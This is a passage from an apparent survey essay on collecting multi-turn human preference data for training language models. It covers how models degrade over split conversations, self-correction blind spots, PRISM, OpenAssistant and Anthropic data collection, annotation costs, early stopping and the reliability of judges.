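*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) examines a separate question, whether models can recover, by testing 15 of them. The study split complete tasks into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per turn. The conversation ends when the model answers correctly or the facts run out, so a model can have several attempts.

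Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations across six kinds of task and found that models performed 39% worse on average when they received a task in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The best runs on each task got only 16% worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models answered too early, filled in missing details with guesses, and then relied on those guesses after the real details arrived. Laban and colleagues write that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

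These results do not identify what in the training data causes the behaviour. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what users mean, rather than to a lack of ability. If they are right, practice at working out what users want might help more than practice at correcting errors.

Newer models still lose performance this way. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The average gain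 over all tasks was only 0.027. Removing earlier replies helped a lot when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had to write code.

Li and colleagues also replaced one earlier reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. Of the 157 with a right or wrong answer, 76 (48.4%) had at least one reply whose replacement led to a correct answer. That figure probably overstates the effect, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt by luck. When they repeated 60 of the strongest interventions, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. Earlier replies clearly affect later ones, but a model that learned to ignore its own earlier replies would also lose useful information.

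A model does not reliably correct an error when the user directly complains about it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that after users questioned a wrong answer to an answerable question, GPT kept it in 72% to 73% of cases. Depending on how the user raised the problem, Claude kept its wrong answer in 57% to 59% of cases, corrected it in 12% to 24%, and gave a new wrong answer in the rest.

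### Whether training data are to blame

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers the most direct evidence about training data. Tsui gave 14 models identical errors, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The *blind spot* is the proportional loss of accuracy when the error is the model's own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot Tsui found was 64.5%.

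Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in common training datasets. The typical example in OpenAssistant's data had none, while typical examples in two datasets of long reasoning had 30 and 170. Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to human demonstrations and preferences, which favour polished, error-free answers.

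This evidence is suggestive but indirect for per-turn data. OpenAssistant continued both sibling replies, so continuing only the preferred reply cannot explain the lack of corrections in its data. Tsui studied corrections within a single answer, and that skill does not seem to carry over to conversations. He found little or no blind spot in models trained to reason at length, but two such models tested by Laban and colleagues, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost in conversations about as badly as the others.

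Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, trained a model on conversations that contained its own early guesses. They split mathematics problems into pieces and had Qwen3-8B respond as each piece arrived. A frozen copy of the same model read the whole problem in one message. As the model in training wrote its final answer, training pushed its probabilities for each next word towards those of the frozen copy. The table compares this with two other ways of training on similar problems:

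| Training | Mathematics, whole problem at once | Mathematics, in pieces | Five other kinds of task, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Imitating correct final answers | 93.3 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) on final answers | 91.3 | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Matching the frozen copy | 90.2 | 82.5 | 49.8 |

The researchers also put a wrong solution into the conversation as though the assistant had written it. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model reached 89.3%. So models can learn to recover from flawed histories, at least when the user has supplied all the facts. But training by imitation on the same conversations did not improve results on mathematics problems given in pieces, so the training method matters as well as the presence of mistakes.

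Lin and colleagues used no human preferences and did not train the earlier replies. None of these experiments compared a model trained only on preferred histories with one trained on a mixture. The worry about missing practice is plausible, but nobody has shown that choose-and-continue data cause the failures that Laban and colleagues measured.

### One opening choice in PRISM

*Path dependence* means that an early event limits what can happen later. It is unusually strong in PRISM, because the model that won the opening turn wrote every later reply, even if its second reply was poor. But in Anthropic's two-model comparisons, a model that lost one turn could win the next.

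The number of later turns a model appears in depends heavily on how often it wins the opening. Each model appeared in about 1,431 openings on average, and each conversation had about 2.4 later turns. If one model won 40% of its openings and another won 10%, the first would have about 1,370 later turns and the second about 340. If a model gave dull opening replies but handled long conversations well, there would be little evidence of that strength.

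The surviving conversations are also a selected group. A winning model's later replies go to people who already liked it, on a subject where it had just done well. Since models do well on different subjects, their later turns probably cover different topics and involve different people. Comparing two models' average scores at turn three would mix these differences with differences in reply quality. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking models on opening turns alone, but their rankings don't cover behaviour in long conversations.

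PRISM's random tie-breaking partly avoids this problem. When models tied for the top score, one was chosen at random to continue, so these conversations resemble a randomized experiment. An analyst could use them to compare models, though few would involve any particular pair. The follow-up experiment, PRISM-X, did give losing models later turns, but this required each participant to follow four conversations.

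### Remedies and their costs

The simplest change is to sometimes continue from a sibling reply chosen at random. The table shows how often a history would contain at least one rejected reply if each of three turns had two replies.

| Rule for continuing | Histories at turn 2 | Histories at turn 3 | User messages | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the preferred reply | 0% | 0% | 3 | 3 |
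| A random reply one time in ten, otherwise the preferred one | 5% | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| A random reply every time | 50% | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Both replies | 50% | 75% | 7 | 7 |

Random continuation requires no extra messages, but people have to carry on from answers they disliked. Some will explain what went wrong, and histories that contain only preferred replies lack such explanations. Others will lose interest or leave, so the method suits paid workers better than customers. Randomising only one turn in ten limits the annoyance, and about one history in ten at the third turn would still contain a rejected reply. A developer should record which continuations were random so that later users of the data don't mistake them for choices.

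Continuing both replies, as OpenAssistant did, produces the same mixture without ignoring anyone's preference. It takes no more messages per comparison, since every rule in the table requires one user message and two replies, but the conversation reaches fewer turns for the same number of messages. OpenAssistant's nine-message tree and a three-turn live chat, which also has nine messages, both provide three comparisons. The tree uses its third comparison on what followed a lower-ranked reply, while the live chat uses it on a third turn.

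OpenAssistant's lower-ranked replies also give a model imperfect practice at recovering from mistakes. The mistakes are those of volunteers, not of the model being trained, and the people who wrote the follow-ups often had not asked the question, so they had little reason to complain about an error. Kilcher and colleagues also filtered out some of the worst replies.

Collecting new conversations with updated models addresses another weakness, which is that old histories contain the replies of old models. Over about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained the best model they could, had workers chat with it, added the new comparisons to the old ones and retrained roughly once a week. The updated models' replies were better and harder to tell apart, and the final reward model predicted workers' choices 67% of the time on data from these models, compared with 74% on data from the first model.

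Bai and colleagues tested whether the benefit came only from having more data. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage of collection, and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three stages. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Newer conversations contained both better replies and better histories, so the test cannot separate their effects.

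Besides requiring weekly retraining, this approach risks making the data less varied, since reinforcement learning narrows the range of replies a model gives. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by running several versions of the model at once. They collected no red-teaming data in this stage, so they never updated the downward conversations in the same way. Fresh collection also does not by itself give models practice at recovering from mistakes. If workers still continue from the better reply, improved models will leave even fewer mistakes in the histories.

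HelpSteer3 does not ask annotators to choose replies as a conversation unfolds. Wang and colleagues took real people's conversations with chatbots, kept the users' messages, and replaced the chatbot's replies in the middle with new ones from the same pool of models that wrote the competing replies. Annotators saw only these new replies in the history before judging the last turn. Wang and colleagues did this to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, even as background, partly because OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use. The method also produces long histories with little effort, averaging 3.5 turns of context, without filtering them by anyone's preferences.

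The drawback is that each user was responding to a reply that is no longer there. Suppose ChatGPT had suggested lamb, and the user wrote, "Please replace the lamb, two of us are vegetarian." If the new middle reply suggests mushroom risotto, the request makes no sense. Annotators may then reward a reply that apologises for a mistake the assistant never made. They could mark both replies as invalid, and Wang and colleagues removed any sample with such a mark, but annotators may not do this when the user's message is only slightly odd.

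The choice of models for the middle turns also matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a test in which models continued from fixed histories instead of their own. A strong fixed history could help by keeping the user's requirements in view, while a weak one might give little benefit or reintroduce errors. The models in HelpSteer3's pool ranged from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters, so its histories probably vary widely in quality. That variety may give a model useful practice, but with other models' mistakes rather than its own.

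A developer could have the model being trained write the middle turns, as Lin and colleagues did. This worked well for their mathematics problems because the user's messages only supplied facts, which stay true whatever the assistant has said. It would work less well for the dinner conversation, where the user's next message depends on what the assistant put on the menu.

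## Annotation effort, early stopping and thin data at depth

Every remedy for one-sided histories takes writing and judging time. Comparisons late in a conversation take the longest to collect, because someone first has to write all the earlier turns.

### The price of a full tree

A full conversation tree with two replies to every user message requires 62 replies and 31 comparisons over five turns. A choose-and-continue conversation of the same length requires 10 replies and 5 comparisons.

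Both methods take the same amount of writing per comparison, but all 31 comparisons in the tree start from one opening message. If that message is the dinner question, all 31 are about one dinner, and 16 of them are at the fifth turn. Six choose-and-continue conversations would take slightly less effort and give 30 comparisons on six subjects.

OpenAssistant's three reviews of every message and three rankings of every sibling set make the total larger still. The table applies those rules to three shapes of conversation:

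| Shape | Writing tasks | Reviews | Rankings | All tasks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-message tree | 9 | 27 | 9 | 45 | 3 |
| Choose-and-continue, five turns | 15 | 45 | 15 | 75 | 5 |
| Full tree, five turns | 93 | 279 | 93 | 465 | 31 |

Each comparison takes 15 tasks in all three cases. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed 625,000 tasks, which would have been enough for only about 1,340 full trees. The project produced 10,968 complete but smaller trees.

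At 45 tasks each, those 10,968 trees account for about 494,000 tasks and leave 131,000 unexplained. Most of the rest probably went into conversations that were never finished. Kilcher and colleagues count 52,159 opening prompts still in the lottery, so roughly one task in twelve produced a prompt that nobody had answered. About 17,000 messages are in trees that were started but not completed. Writing the prompts, and writing and reviewing those messages, would take about 120,000 tasks. The close match with 131,000 is partly luck, since the settings changed during the project and complete trees averaged slightly fewer than nine messages.

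If each complete tree supplied three comparisons, each comparison took about 19 tasks. The tasks varied a lot in size. Writing an assistant reply could require research, while reviewing a user's follow-up was usually quick, because the settings called for the full set of labels in only one in ten such reviews.

### What paid conversations cost

PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour, and the work took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 people that comes to £15,750, or £0.58 for each of the 27,172 turns they rated. Kirk and colleagues give a slightly lower total of £14,850. Both figures include time spent on the opening survey but leave out the recruitment platform's fees, the cost of running 21 models and the researchers' own work.

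OpenAssistant did not pay its contributors, but if its tasks took two minutes on average (a guess), 19 of them at PRISM's pay rate would cost £5.70, about ten times as much as a PRISM turn. The extra work gave OpenAssistant replies written by people and three rankings of each set.

Meta's Community Alignment paid far more. Zhang and colleagues report hourly rates from $28 to $90, which the labelling company set according to country and education. PRISM participants spent about 3.9 minutes per rated turn, including the survey. At that pace, each Community Alignment turn would have cost between $1.80 and $5.80, and all 233,319 comparisons between $420,000 and $1.35 million. The turns probably took longer, because annotators read four replies each time and often had to explain their choice.

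Checking the annotators added to the annotation effort. Each one first completed ten practice conversations, compared with a median of 26 conversations per person in the released data. About 9% of the practice tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four replies was related to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues dropped anyone who failed two of these tests and held back each group of 500 annotators until the group had passed 85% of the tests. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 people.

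The way a project pays its workers can matter as much as the amount. Bai and colleagues hired some of Anthropic's workers on Upwork, a freelancing site where hourly pay was easy to arrange, and found it easier to encourage very good conversations there. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. Slow replies can also raise costs. Some of Anthropic's models wrote several drafts, usually 16, and a reward model picked the one to show. Workers pointed out that these chats were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay.

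Judging alone can cost almost as much as a whole turn in PRISM. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models from human and AI labels, estimates that one human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. A PRISM turn cost £0.58, or about $0.73 at the exchange rate of late 2023, and that included writing the user's message.

Live chat uses annotators' time efficiently partly because the judge has already read the history. In PRISM, a user message averages 13 words and a reply 89. An outside judge who compares two replies at the fourth turn reads about 319 words of history and 178 words of replies, or 497 words for one comparison. The person having the conversation reads about 712 words over the four turns and makes four comparisons, or 178 words per comparison. An outside judge who rates every turn of a saved conversation also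 avoids some of the rereading.

Rating every turn still takes much more work than rating a conversation once. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a comparison of ways to evaluate chatbots, paid $0.60 for a set of ratings of one whole dialogue. For ratings of every turn, it paid $0.70 per quality rated, for a total of $2,240 across 400 dialogues, or $5.60 per dialogue. That is about nine times as much, so the turn ratings cost less per verdict only if a dialogue had more than about nine turns to rate.

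### How many conversations get that far

PRISM's conversations averaged 3.4 turns. The software required two turns in each conversation, and 11,150 turns came third or later.

Kirk and colleagues write that most conversations have two turns, but their other figures suggest that two was the most common length and accounted for no more than half of them. The standard deviation is only 1.6 turns. If over half the conversations had stopped at two, the rest would have had to average about five turns with unusually little variation.

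If the same share of conversations continued after every turn from the second on, that share would have to be roughly 58% to produce 11,150 further turns. A direct count using Community Alignment's codebook gives similar shares. About 60% of the conversations with replies at the second turn also had them at the third, and 65% of those went on to the fourth, where the design stopped.

OpenAssistant publishes no count of its sibling sets by depth, but its totals allow a rough estimate. Outside the lottery, the first release has 39,670 user messages and 69,614 assistant replies. If no user message had more than two replies, between about 30,000 and 35,000 of them had exactly two, which gives a pair to compare. At most 14,338 of these were opening prompts, so more than half of the sibling sets must belong to later turns. Some of these sets are in unfinished trees that volunteers never ranked.

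The table covers all three collections. PRISM's figures from the third turn on come from the 58% model, and OpenAssistant's are based on the assumption that every complete tree followed the nine-message plan.

| Turn | PRISM: turns rated | Community Alignment: conversations with replies | OpenAssistant: sibling sets in complete trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,011 | 90,083 | About 11,000 |
| 2 | 8,011 | 83,976 | About 22,000 |
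| 3 | About 4,700 | 50,419 | Few |
| 4 | About 2,700 | 32,537 | Few |
| 5 and later | About 3,800 | None | Few |

By the fourth turn, PRISM probably had a third of its conversations left and Community Alignment 36%. OpenAssistant has almost no comparisons after the second turn, but only because of the target size of its trees, so a project with a higher target could go deeper without persuading anyone to stay longer. The larger trees in OpenAssistant's second release probably contain more third-turn comparisons.

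### The conversations that end early

Losing conversations at later turns can bias the data as well as shrink it, because people don't stop at random. They stop when they have their answer, when the answers annoy them, when the topic runs out, or when they want to finish the job and get paid.

Pay may have encouraged short conversations in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues' cost estimate for every country comes to £9.90 per participant, which would fit a flat fee. If the fee was flat, each extra turn lowered a participant's hourly earnings. But only 74 of the 1,396 people who held conversations stopped at two turns every time, so the short conversations did not come from a separate group of hurried people. The rest went further at least once, probably because of the topic, the replies, or the instruction to vary the length.

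Topic alone could change what late comparisons represent, because conversations on some topics run longer than others. Suppose 100 conversations are split evenly between quick recipe requests and discussions of politics, and 20% of the recipe conversations and 80% of the political ones go past turn two. The third turn then has 10 recipe conversations and 40 political ones. A reward model trained on these would learn what people want late in a conversation mostly from political discussions.

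A developer could correct this by giving each remaining recipe conversation four times the weight of a political one. The two topics would then count equally, but the 50 conversations would provide only as much information as about 32 equally weighted ones. The correction also works only when the reasons people left were recorded. PRISM's files include the type of each conversation and the score of every reply, so a developer could check whether people who gave low scores at the second turn were more likely to leave. If they were, average scores would rise at later turns even if the models' replies never improved.

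OpenAssistant's gaps are not random either, because volunteers could skip messages they didn't want to answer. The missing replies are probably on subjects that were hard, dull or unpleasant. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed volunteers through the project's chat server. Of the 270 who answered, 62% found the tasks enjoyable and 41% found them repetitive, but people who had already lost interest were the least likely to see the survey.

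A collector could assign each conversation a random length before it starts and pay for each turn. Whether a conversation reached the fifth turn would then depend much less on how it was going. But someone assigned five turns who has the menu and the shopping list by turn three would have to invent two more questions. Asking people why they stopped would be cheaper and would at least tell a developer which correction to make.

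### How many people judge each comparison

PRISM and Anthropic's data have one judge per comparison, OpenAssistant has three, and Community Alignment has ten or more for 2,582 of its opening prompts.

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers gives a rough estimate of how often a single judgment is right. If two judges each pick the better reply with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that each is right about 75% of the time. This assumes that one reply is better and that researchers and workers are equally reliable, neither of which is certain.

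People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, participants judged some pairs of replies twice, in separate sessions. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called a reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could be off by about ten points. Still, it is not far above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers, so much of their disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency rather than different standards.

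Outside judges of single turns do no better. *What is wrong with you?* (2022), a study of automatic chatbot evaluation, had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each chatbot reply in 119 written dialogues as disliked, somewhat liked or liked. Their agreement was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some replies got three different ratings, and one of the researchers had to settle those.

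Some disagreement between annotators reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. Among PRISM's American participants, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's top choice in an opening turn. On a question about abortion or religion, a majority vote produces a cleaner label by discarding what the minority wanted. Community Alignment's repeated prompts are meant to measure that split, but ten people give only a rough estimate. If half of a population prefers one reply, the number choosing it in a sample of ten will usually fall between two and eight.

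### Spending a fixed budget

Whether a second and third judgment of the same comparison are worth collecting depends on how much a new comparison costs. If each judge is right 75% of the time, a majority of three is right about 84% of the time. In the standard theory of learning from noisy labels, a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the chance that it is wrong. One majority label is therefore worth about 1.9 single labels, but it takes three times as much judging.

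In OpenAssistant, the extra rankings were worth the effort. Writing and reviewing the three messages behind a comparison took 12 tasks, so a comparison would have taken 13 tasks with one ranking and took 15 with three. The two extra tasks nearly doubled the value of the label. In a live chat, producing a new comparison takes less work than checking an old one. The participant writes a short message and reads two replies, while a second judge at the fourth turn must read almost 500 words. Single judgments are the sensible choice there, at least for training data.

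Bai and colleagues openly made the same bet, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. Their largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned only from the workers' choices. This suggests that training on many noisy labels averaged out some of the noise, but the comparison uses the same small sample as the 63% figure.

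Each added comparison helps less as the dataset grows. In the same experiments, the reward model's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled, so going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 added about as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000. At a far larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set brought almost no gain, while curated pairs kept improving the reward model. Most per-turn collections are much smaller, so new conversations should still help, provided that the replies and judgments are reasonable.

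Test pairs are worth labeling several times. If a quarter of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score only about 75% and would be hard to tell from a mediocre one. With five judges per pair, the majority label would be right about 90% of the time, and a project could afford that for a few hundred pairs.

When a model writes the replies, adding siblings takes less annotation effort than any other addition. At PRISM's average length, two replies total 178 words and four total 356. Two replies have two possible orders and four have 24, so twice the reading gives up to about four and a half times the information. Getting the full gain requires that people can rank all four reliably and that the replies differ enough to rank, which they often didn't after PRISM's opening turn.

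*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated this trade-off for test sets by fixing the number of pairwise judgments and varying the number of replies per prompt. With more replies, a reward model's test accuracy better predicted how well it would pick the best of several candidates, but the benefit faded quickly. More replies did not significantly improve predictions of reinforcement learning results. The simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula and never got tired, so the benefit would probably fade sooner with real people.

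Comparisons at later turns are the hardest to collect through live chat. If PRISM's conversations dropped off as the 58% model predicts, about one in five reached a fifth turn. Collecting 1,000 fifth-turn comparisons would then take about 5,100 conversations and £10,000, or £10 per comparison. Those conversations would also produce about 16 comparisons at other turns for each one at the fifth, so live chat is a poor choice only for a project that already has enough comparisons at those other turns.

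Such a project can take saved conversations and have outside judges compare new replies at the fifth turn, as in a final-turn comparison. Each judge would read about 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes at an ordinary reading speed. If deciding takes as long again, each judgment would cost about £0.75 at PRISM's rate. The £10 would pay for 13 judgments, enough for three judges on each of four pairs.

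This reduces the effort needed for late comparisons, but it doesn't correct for early stopping, because the saved histories that reach a fifth turn still come from the people and topics that lasted that long. A project that plans to reuse histories this way should therefore assign some conversation lengths at random while collecting the histories.
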